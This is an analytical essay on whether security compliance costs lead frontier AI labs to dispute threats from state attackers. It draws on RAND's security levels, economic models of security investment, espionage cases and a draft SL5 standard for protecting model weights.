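# Security compliance costs as a motive for disputing state-level threats to frontier AI

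## State-level attackers, security levels and the claim about cost

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the know-how behind them, from theft, copying and tampering. Frontier labs, the companies that train these models, face attackers ranging from lone hobbyists to the intelligence services of large countries. Ordinary good practice is enough to stop a hobbyist, but stopping a determined intelligence service is very expensive and slows research. A company that would have to do this therefore has a reason to treat such an attacker as unlikely, unstoppable or someone else's responsibility. People in AI governance disagree about whether companies act on that reason when they write security policies or argue over proposed laws. This question is easily confused with whether the reason exists at all and whether foreign governments really do threaten the models.

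### Model weights and why a state might steal them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its model weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit the training data. The developer stores the weights in files, which take up terabytes for a frontier model. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without the developer.

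*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a non-profit research organisation in the United States, argues for guarding the weights above other assets because they condense everything expensive about a model, including the data, the computing and the engineering. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of its network, and computers to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them. RAND's researchers put the running cost below half a US cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. At that rate, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy.

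A state that stole a model would gain more than the savings. A lab that sells access to its model can turn customers away, watch for abuse and train the model to decline dangerous requests, but it loses all of these controls over a stolen copy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that adversaries can fine-tune away the safety measures, which means removing them with a short round of further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to deploy models safely. A government could use a rival country's best model for cyberattacks or weapons research with nobody outside watching.

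There are also reasons to doubt that weights are what a spy service would want most. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, compares weights with the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen technique is useless until someone with enough chips, data and engineers applies it. But the technique can then improve every later model, and it may be compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A state with a strong AI industry might well prefer the technique.

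Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also reduce the value of stolen weights. There is no point in guarding individual copies of them, and the closer they come to the frontier, the less a thief gains by stealing a private model. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected this to make security less of a priority for companies during 2025, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had brought open models closer to those of the leading American labs.

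### Threat models and RAND's five levels

A threat model describes the attackers a defence should stop, including their resources and goals. Every organisation has one, if only by default, because no budget covers every possible attacker. RAND's researchers observed in 2024 that discussions of commercial companies often leave out high-priority operations by nation-states. They accepted that each company should draw up its own threat model, because security teams hold information that they cannot responsibly publish. But one team's idiosyncratic view of the threats to a frontier model could have consequences far outside the company, so they wanted officials to be able to question it.

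To create a common scale, they interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each capacity describes an operation and its resources, so the same intelligence service may run many OC4 operations and occasionally an OC5 one. A matching scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes systems that should stop each class of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both sets of definitions in 2026.

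| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who is in it | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most |
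| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources and better access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops them |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most |
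| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest priorities of the most capable states | SL5: might plausibly stop most |

A state-level attacker here means one that operates at OC4 or OC5. The budgets understate the difference between such an attacker and a criminal gang. An OC4 team also has legal cover at home, access to intercepted communications and infrastructure that its government built up over years. It can reuse much of its equipment, so its next attack costs far less than the same attack would cost a newcomer. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Each has a budget of up to $10 million, about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

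The definitions are more cautious at the higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. RAND attached no number to "likely", but Dean asked for a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal frontier weights in under two months. He estimated that in December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 for weights and Google perhaps at SL3, which would have left all three unable to defend against states. This is one outside forecaster's judgement, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since added security staff. The step from SL3 to SL4 is the expensive one here, because the upper levels reshape how a company works and may require a government's help.

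The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but differed much more over OC4 and OC5. Eight of the 38 attack methods RAND catalogued were probably out of reach for everyone below OC4. Even some senior security experts either had not heard of certain state tools or assumed they could not work. Many of the national security specialists interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A competent engineer at an AI company, working from public evidence, could therefore judge the state threat to be low without considering the cost of security.

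### The claim about cost

The claim that cost leads companies to dispute the threat has five parts, and it needs all of them.

1. Defence against state-level attackers is costly.
2. The cost falls on the company.
3. Accepting that the threat is real triggers the cost.
4. Companies dispute the threat.
5. They dispute it because of the cost.

A company has a cost motive to discount state-level attackers, however dangerous they are, if defending against them is expensive, the company pays for the defence, and accepting the threat commits it to paying. A company can have this motive without anyone acting on it. The motive disappears if any of the three conditions fails. For example, a company whose government paid for the guards, vetting and special buildings would lose no money by accepting the threat.

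Whether accepting the threat triggers the cost depends on the setting. If a law obliged developers to defend against every attacker they could foresee, or a company policy tied each listed attacker to a set of defences, naming foreign intelligence services as a threat could cost a developer many millions of dollars. In other settings it costs almost nothing. A warning to investors, for example, does not bind a company to SL4. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave such a warning in its filing with the US securities regulator before its stock market listing in November 2026, saying that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff.

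The same article, which draws on a Financial Times investigation, is evidence against the broad claim that companies dispute the threat. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Both companies clearly believe someone might spy on them. They could still resist a legal duty to keep out the world's best spies, and their response to such a duty would test the claim better than their hiring does.

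The hardest part of the claim to show is that cost is the reason for a denial, because outsiders can see a company's statements and budgets but have to guess at its reasons. A company might dispute the threat because it finds the public evidence thin, and it lacks the classified intelligence that governments have, a limitation that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes. It might object to regulation of any kind, or fear that a duty to guard weights would end the practice of publishing them. These motives may be strong, but they are separate from the cost of security. Cost could also influence executives without their noticing, if dread of an expensive conclusion makes them question the evidence for it more closely, so the claim could be true even of an executive who sincerely doubts the threat.

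Some kinds of evidence would help show whether cost motivates companies to dispute the threat. Internal documents might show that managers set a budget first and then chose which attackers to consider based on it. A company might change its mind about foreign spies soon after a government offered to pay for the defences. One could also check whether the companies that would have to spend the largest share of their income on security are the quickest to dismiss the threat. But small companies would have to spend the largest share, and they are also the least likely to own anything a foreign state wants, so they would dismiss the threat more often even if cost played no part.

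### Six ways to avoid the cost

A company that wants to avoid security compliance costs could dispute the threat or argue on other grounds. Here are six positions it could take, each with an invented sentence of the kind a company might write.

- Denying that states want the weights: "No foreign government needs our model when it can download one nearly as good."
- Denying that states could take them: "Our present controls already keep every intruder away from the weights."
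- Scoping out, which means declaring that a class of attacker is not one the defences must stop, without denying that it exists: "This policy covers criminals and insiders; attacks by governments fall outside it."
- Calling defence impossible: "If a major power wants our weights, it will get them whatever we spend."
- Assigning defence to government: "Protecting companies from foreign spies is a job for the security services."
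- Objecting to the price while saying nothing of the threat: "This requirement would put small developers out of business."

Strictly speaking, a company disputes the threat only when it denies that states want the weights or that they could take them. A company can declare state attackers out of scope without denying that they exist. One that calls defence impossible takes the attacker very seriously, and one that assigns the work to government has usually conceded that there is work to do. A company can also object to the cost whatever it believes about foreign intelligence services. A letter that discusses only cost shows that cost matters to its author, but it is weak evidence that the author thinks the threat is unreal.

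Some people who would not pay for the defences also support several of these positions. Dean reproduces the results of workshop polls in which security professionals largely agreed that companies would need government assistance to reach SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some measures for protecting know-how at the top two levels might be impossible without that assistance. A company that says it needs government help may therefore be repeating expert opinion.

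The argument from impossibility is weaker. It is most plausible for OC5, where little protection is assured even under RAND's own definition, but it does not show that defending against OC4 is impossible. A lab that could not keep out a billion-dollar operation might still defeat most $10 million ones, which are far more common.

### Motive and truth

A company that saves money by judging a state attack unlikely may still be right, but its motive affects how much its judgement should persuade a listener. Suppose the company would deny the threat 90 per cent of the time if the threat were small and 80 per cent of the time if it were large, because denial is convenient either way. A listener who starts at even odds and hears a denial should raise the probability of a small threat only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. The company would admit the threat 10 per cent of the time if it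 were small and 20 per cent of the time if it were large, so a listener who starts at even odds and hears an admission should raise the probability of a large threat to 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 67 per cent. These figures are made up, but in general a statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than a convenient one.

Claims from people who gain from alarm deserve the same skepticism. Security firms sell more when customers fear spies, and intelligence agencies can ask for larger budgets. A rich lab might welcome a security rule that it could afford to follow and its smaller rivals could not. These motives don't settle whether states are targeting the models, which depends on what states have done and tried to do.

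### The public record of state espionage

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier lab's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by anyone as of December 2025, and the prominent cases of 2026 concern other secrets. RAND's 2024 study counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral, but attributes neither to a state.

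The strongest case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took thousands of pages of confidential information, including material on the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended the theft to benefit China's government or knew that it would, but upheld the theft verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

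Other cases rest on allegation or attribution. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, over a recorder hidden in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The engineer faces no espionage charge, and the government has not said whether a state was involved, according to Washington Post reporting carried in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the security firm Proofpoint blames a China-aligned group for posing as an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. US agencies also accuse Chinese AI firms of "industrial-scale" theft, chiefly through distillation,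 according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs and requires no access to the weights.

The rest is inference. The security professionals in Dean's workshop polls strongly agreed with the forecast that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Since states hide their successful thefts, the lack of a confirmed one is only weak evidence that none has happened, and it is not evidence that one has.

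## Economic theory of when a company gains by discounting state attackers

In *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in *Science*, Anderson and Moore argued that a system is especially likely to fail when the person guarding it is not the person who suffers from the failure. One of their examples is bank fraud. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction, unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with claiming that their cash machines were secure and that a customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think that bank staff grew careless because they knew customers' complaints would not be taken seriously.

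The British banks moved the cost of fraud onto their customers by denying the problem. An AI company might similarly hope to avoid a cost by denying that foreign spies are a threat. But the banks that denied the problem also spent more on it than banks that didn't, so a company's public denial is a poor guide to its security budget.

### Who bears the harm of a stolen model

An externality is an effect of someone's decision that falls on other people. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution because the owner of an infected machine does not bear the full consequences. A person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk but nothing to stop the same virus from attacking Microsoft's website. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) applies this reasoning to companies and concludes that externalities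 may lead to "rational underinvestment" in security. Managers can therefore spend less than would be best for society without being foolish or dishonest.

Nevo makes the same argument about AI in an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. Suppose a foreign government plants a backdoor, a hidden way into a model, and saves it for a war. The backdoor doesn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

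The Council of Economic Advisers explains that a company whose know-how is stolen loses its monopoly on it, so its future revenue may fall and investors may charge it more for capital. The developer's loss is largest if the thief sells a competing product. A spy agency that uses a stolen model for weapons research takes no customers from the developer, although it may do far more damage to everyone else.

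The company may also never learn of the theft. The Council notes that companies often fail to notice breaches by states. It estimated the cost of cyber incidents from how share prices moved after news of 290 incidents at 186 companies, but a theft that nobody reports doesn't affect the share price. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage observes that if the public never finds out about a hack, users and national security could suffer while the company suffers no direct financial or reputational harm.

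Lawsuits could make a company pay for some of the harm, but only up to what the company is worth. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball. If someone used an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, and Anthropic was worth $800 billion, the company would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage. Being liable for more than $800 billion would give it no further reason to be careful.

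In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model, companies invest too little in security because their clients cannot observe how much they invest. In the model, a regulator can correct this equally well by setting a minimum level of security or by making companies bear their clients' losses. When the possible harm exceeds the value of the company, the minimum standard looks more reliable. But it also gives companies more reason to argue about the threat, because the regulator has to decide which attackers the standard should stop.

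### How much a company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model of a company's security budget. It uses four quantities:

- *L* is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one.
- *v* is the vulnerability, the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company adds no security.
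- *z* is the money the company spends on additional security.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attempt succeeds after the company has spent *z*.

The expected loss without further spending is *vL*. Each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The company chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

[*v* − *S(z, v)*] *L* − *z*

It should therefore keep spending until the last dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss.

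Gordon and Loeb then studied two families of formulas for *S*. In one, spending reduces the risk exponentially: *S* = *v*e^(−*az*), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. The best level of spending is then ln(*avL*)/*a*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *avL*. The share reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37 per cent, when *x* equals e, about 2.72. It is lower when security is very effective, because a small amount is enough, and when security is very ineffective, because the company does better to spend little or nothing. The share has the same upper limit in the other family, and in that family's simplest version it never passes 25 per cent.

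Suppose a lab faces a 10 per cent chance that a state steals its model, and the theft would cost the lab $2 billion. Its expected loss is $200 million, so it should spend at most about $74 million on security. If the theft would cost society as a whole $50 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion and the spending ceiling rises to about $1.84 billion. These figures are invented, but any lab that bears one twenty-fifth of the harm has a ceiling one twenty-fifth as high as society's.

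We can't tell from the ceilings what either would actually spend, because that depends on how well security works. The table applies the exponential formula to the same invented losses.

| Remaining risk removed by an extra $1 million | Lab's best spending | Resulting chance of theft | Society's best spending | Resulting chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.4% | $74 million | 3.7% | $310 million | 0.15% |
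| About 0.5% | Nothing | 10% | $644 million | 0.4% |
| About 0.05% | Nothing | 10% | $1.84 billion | 3.7% |

When security is cheap and effective, the lab spends a substantial sum, but the socially optimal amount is about four times as much. When security is expensive, the lab spends nothing, because its first $1 million would reduce its own expected loss by only about $109,000, but the socially optimal amount is still $1.84 billion. Over this range, the gap grows as protection becomes more expensive. This suggests companies will fall furthest short on defences against states, which cost much more than defences against criminals.

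### What a denial is worth

A company gains by disputing the threat only if doing so changes someone else's decision, such as a legislator's vote on a security rule. The argument so far explains why a company would spend too little, but a lab could fully believe that foreign spies want its model and still spend only $74 million. It would gain nothing by fooling itself, because if it underestimated the threat, it would spend too little even for its own interests.

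In the first row of the table, the lab voluntarily spends $74 million on security and has an expected loss of another $74 million, for a total of about $147 million when calculated from unrounded figures. If a law required it to spend $310 million, its total cost would be about $313 million. Avoiding the law would therefore be worth about $166 million to the lab. If publicly denying the threat made the law 5 percentage points less likely to pass, the denial would be worth about $8 million, minus any damage to the lab's credibility.

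But a lab might gain the same 5 points by objecting to the cost, or by saying that stopping foreign spies is the government's job. Neither argument would embarrass the lab if a theft later came to light. Economic theory therefore suggests that a lab has good reason to resist the law, but less reason to do so by denying the threat.

The theory also gives a company a reason to call defence impossible. For the exponential family, Gordon and Loeb found that a company should spend little or nothing on protecting information that is almost certain to leak anyway. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 per cent. A company that believes a major power will get in regardless of its defences would save money by giving up, and its belief might be sincere.

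### Where the model breaks down

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assumed that a company cares only about average outcomes, so losing $1 million for certain is no worse than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, so the $50 billion example probably understates what society should spend.

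Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent ceiling does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a formula that satisfies all the original assumptions but makes it worth spending up to 50 per cent of the expected loss. By relaxing one smoothness condition, he could raise the figure to nearly 100 per cent. He also saw no reason to assume that Gordon and Loeb's formulas describe any real defence.

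Real security spending comes in large lumps, but Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that even a small amount helps. A half-finished secure building offers little protection against a spy agency. Gordon and Loeb accept that a large enough fixed cost would lead a company to spend nothing at all.

Finally, Gordon and Loeb's model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but a state chooses its targets and adapts to their defences. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) lets the attacker invest in defeating the defender's security measures, and finds that the defender should then spend more than is optimal in Gordon and Loeb's model. Better defences can also deter attacks. In a numerical example in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), where the defender moves first and the attacker responds, deterrence costs the defender 2.58 units if it can also invest in repairing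 breaches faster, and 3.40 if it cannot. A company that uses Gordon and Loeb's model could therefore underestimate how much it gains from security.

### The race between labs

Nevo's other reason for underinvestment is competition, since a lab that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage. Brundage thinks the main burden is lost time rather than money. If fewer employees can use the weights directly, fewer can contribute to research, and separating teams so that nobody knows too much means fewer people look at each problem. When he wrote, he judged that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A measure that slowed a company's research by half would be "simply untenable", though he adds that most measures would slow it far less than that.

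*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that global competition might discourage security spending that companies see as a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem and gives it as the reason the company won't commit on its own to everything it recommends for the industry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of racing for a prize from the effect of the risk each lab imposes on the others. In the paper, three labs each decide how much computing to put into making models more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three, and each lab counts only its own share of that risk. The racing labs pass through a critical period of AI development in 18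 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend it to 69 months.

The race matters more than the externality in Gan's main scenario. With a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the race before the externality closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. With a 25 per cent chance, it closes 69 per cent. These shares depend on which is removed first, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65 and 44 per cent respectively. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less of the benefit.

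These numbers don't carry over directly to security. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing into research, then adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced that result, so the model was bound to show strong competition. The model also covers catastrophes caused by the labs' own systems, not theft. A lab in a race has its own reason to prevent theft, because a stolen AI model could help a foreign rival catch up.

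Labs also depend on each other's defences. If three labs have equally good models, a state only needs to steal from the least secure one. Anderson and Moore compare this situation to a medieval city where each family guards a stretch of the wall and the laziest family determines everyone's safety. A lab that spends heavily on security may just divert attackers to another lab. Bono argues, without a formal proof, that companies can therefore spend too much on their own defences, since each wants to be a harder target than the others, and too little on sharing information about attacks.

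If a lab's main worry is the race with its competitors, it should be more willing to accept a security rule that binds all of them than to act alone. A lab that refuses to act alone and also opposes a common rule must have some other objection, unless it fears foreign competitors that the rule would not cover.

### Frontier labs, startups and open-weight developers

Defending against state attackers would cost a frontier lab money and slow its research. That gives it the clearest motive of this kind to discount the threat, but it also owns the models that states are most likely to want, so it has more to lose from a theft than anyone else in the industry.

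Most startups would pay nothing at first, because laws on frontier AI tend to apply only above some threshold of size or cost, as California's SB 1047 would have done. A startup would face the cost only if it grew past the threshold, or if the labs whose models it uses raised their prices or restricted access. A startup with a 1 per cent chance of one day facing a $100 million bill has an expected cost of $1 million, which might justify signing a letter but hardly a lobbying campaign.

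*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain, in which competing companies build products on one provider's language model. These companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits. Tsoy studies problems such as toxic output and misuse, which customers can sometimes see. It is harder for customers to tell whether the provider's weights are safe from spies, so a startup would have little evidence to justify charging them more.

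An open-weight developer has nothing left to guard once it has published a model. But if a rule required it to keep the weights away from foreign governments, it could comply only by not publishing. It would then lose its way of doing business, which could be worth far more than the price of guards and secure buildings. The developer also has more reason to deny that a state would gain much from having a model than to deny that states steal them.

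Gan's model partly supports openness. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But Gan notes that real releases come late, leave out some research and also reach foreign rivals.

### Reasons to exaggerate the threat

Some companies would gain if officials took foreign spies more seriously. A lab that wants to protect its trade secrets may welcome help from the intelligence services. A lab that sells to the government may want to look like the secure choice. Nevo reports that the value of AI-related federal contracts rose almost 1,200 per cent in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. He also proposes that the United States build data centres secure against the most capable states, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these centres and run them through partnerships with industry.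 A lab that hoped to use one would have good reason to stress the danger.

Security rules can also hurt a large company's smaller competitors. A rule that costs every developer $310 million a year would take less than 2 per cent of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion but bankrupt one that earns $200 million. Anderson and Moore describe a related pattern in software, where companies commonly neglect security while they compete for market share, then add too much once they dominate, to lock their customers in. If AI follows this pattern, a company might play down the threat while it is small and emphasize it once it is large.

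Anthropic's policy asks that whoever decides which developers must make a safety case spare smaller ones "unnecessary compliance burden", which is some evidence against this suspicion. But Anthropic gives up little by making this request, and its position on an actual bill would be better evidence.

### Telling cost apart from other motives

A company that disputes the threat from state attackers because of compliance costs can look much like one that sincerely doubts the threat, dislikes all regulation or fears lawsuits over a security duty. But companies with these different reasons would be expected to react differently to the same event.

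| Event | Cost motive | Sincere doubt about the threat | Dislike of regulation | Fear of liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays for the defences but keeps the duty | Stops disputing the threat | Still doubts it | Still opposes the duty | Still opposes the duty |
| Lawmakers rule out lawsuits but keep the duty | Still disputes the threat | Still doubts it | Still opposes the duty | Drops its objection |
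| Lawmakers remove the security duty but keep the rest of the bill | Loses interest in the threat | Still doubts it, with less reason to say so | Opposes the bill as before | Opposes whatever could still lead to lawsuits |
| Strong public evidence of a state theft appears | Finds another argument against paying | Changes its mind | Opposes the duty as before | Worries more about lawsuits |
| The company discusses spies where no duty follows | Calls the threat serious | Expresses the same doubt | May call the threat serious | Chooses words that limit its legal risk |

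The best test of the cost motive is to offer to pay for a company's security measures. The offer must cover slower research as well as equipment and staff, because a lab that rejected free guards to avoid delaying its next model would still be acting on cost. It is easier to compare what a company tells lawmakers with what it tells investors, since both are often public, but a company that dislikes all regulation might also tell the two groups different things.

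Sincere doubt is harder to separate from concern about compliance costs when the doubt is about whether defence can work. Brundage uses the term "security doomer" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He finds this view reasonable but disagrees. Weights are enormous files that few people need to handle directly, so a data centre could limit how quickly they leave, and governments and companies could share the cost of developing such protections. A confirmed theft would change the mind of someone who doubted that states were trying, but it might strengthen a doomer's belief that defence is hopeless. A doomer may also openly cite slower research as a reason, so compliance costs can be part of an honest argument as well as a hidden motive.

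Economic theory cannot establish whether the threat is real, because the chance of an attack is an input to the model. It also cannot show that any particular executive acted on the motive. The size of the motive depends on how much it would cost to stop a state attacker and how much the security measures would delay research, and engineers have to supply those figures.

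## Engineering estimates and expert interviews on the cost of stopping states

Engineers have described the defences against state attackers in great detail but have rarely estimated their cost. RAND's 2024 study lists what each security level would require, and a group of security specialists published a draft standard for SL5 in 2026. Both include guards and secure buildings, which cost money, and restrictions on who can use the weights, which software can run near them and how much data can leave. These restrictions slow research and sometimes drive away customers.

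### From SL3 to SL5

The table gives RAND's main requirements for the three highest levels. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | At most 100 people can run their own code on them, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network and 20 can copy them | As SL3, with vetting modelled on the US programme for nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works with them alone |
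| Data leaving | Limits on some connections, for example 1% of the size of the weights a year | A hardware limit on all connections together, for example 5% a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from a fully isolated network |
| Software and hardware | Suppliers that the lab has reviewed | Approved applications only, and hardware with audited code | Built in-house or recommended by an extremely reliable source |
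| Security staff | 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | About 100 or more | The SL4 team plus a dedicated group that hunts for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An independent layer should still hold after every other layer has failed. The number of layers rises because state attackers may have a stock of zero-days, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about.

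Even at SL3, the limits on access would change daily work. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading American lab used the weights in their research in late 2024. More than 800 of them would lose the ability to run any code they liked on the model. They could still use it through narrower interfaces, and RAND thinks good interfaces would recover much of the lost productivity. But researchers would have to replace many popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, because those tools need full access to the weights. Security staff would also review every sensitive action before it ran, which RAND accepts could cause significant delays.

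RAND expects SL4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency". The lab would keep the weights on physically separate machines and ban phones and laptops nearby. Any change to the code that handles the weights would wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues could spot sabotage. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the software review because they depend on so much outside code, so the lab would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own. Auditing the hardware would be even harder, and RAND names network cards and GPUs (the chips that train and run models) as particularly large gaps. Ordinary cloud services probably couldn't meet these conditions.

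At SL4, the security team could veto commercially important product decisions. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. If the service failed, engineers could not repair it by plugging an outside device into the isolated network. If someone lost an encryption key, the data would be permanently lost, because a way to recover the key would also give attackers a way to steal it.

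SL5 allows one alternative to a fully isolated network, which is to seal the weights inside devices that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND expected labs to need such devices to serve customers, but knew of none that existed. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes lab security staff, wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, version 0.1, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on what a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips.

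The draft puts a lab's most sensitive research on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Within it, smaller isolated areas called "weight enclaves" hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Researchers can test new ideas fairly freely in the wider network, but they cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They must first test the code and sign it cryptographically. The draft separates the two areas to limit how much security slows research, since most experimental code never needs access to the protected weights.

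Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a lab wants to move more data out of an enclave than its limit allows, someone has to carry it on encrypted disks. This could end training across distant sites, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, and couriers would deliver those updates much more slowly than a fast cable. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day. Otherwise, a lab would have to fit each training run into a single site, however much computing it owned elsewhere. The researchers have not settled on the ban on direct network links, and they ask for evidence on whether two encryption devices from different makers could protect a long-distance link.

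Every room with access to the protected network, including remote offices, would follow the rules US intelligence agencies use for secure rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling must fully enclose the room, normally without windows. Shielding keeps radio signals from escaping, and everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors. Staff cannot bring in wireless devices or hold video calls. The racks in the enclaves would get a further 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

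The draft sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access. People in the top tiers would sit for interviews about their character and reliability, report foreign contacts and give notice of travel. Only people in the top tier could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and they would always have to go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to guard against a top-priority state operation. They also leave open whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want.

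Chip makers would have to do some of the work. The draft requires AI chips that protect the weights even if an intruder controls the computer around them. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips do not meet this requirement, and that the threat models behind commercial chip security exclude physical attacks. New protections take years to develop and must be in the design before manufacturing starts, so a lab that waits for a confirmed theft will not be able to buy them then.

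Losing customers could be the largest cost to a lab's business. Nothing on the protected network is open to the public, so a lab could not sell access over the internet to a model that it kept there. Thiergart and colleagues consider a lab that is close to automating its own research, and expect it to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. If they are right, such a lab might accept losing outside customers for that model, but a lab that still depended on subscriptions to its best model could not.

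### A limit on how fast data can leave

An internet connection can be fast enough to send a research team's written results but so slow that copying the model weights would take years. This limit works even if nobody detects the thief, because the thief has to use the same connection as everyone else.

If a model's weights take up two terabytes and a thief wants them within 60 days, which is close to what Dean assumed for a theft in late 2024, the thief must extract about 386 kilobytes a second. To make the theft take a year, the lab must limit everything leaving the site to about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 tokens of output a second at four bytes per token.

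This bandwidth is plenty for a research team but very little for a public service. If each active user receives 50 tokens a second, the connection can serve only about 320 users at once. A service with 10 million daily users who each receive 10,000 tokens a day would send out 400 gigabytes a day. A connection that could handle this traffic could also send out the whole model in five days.

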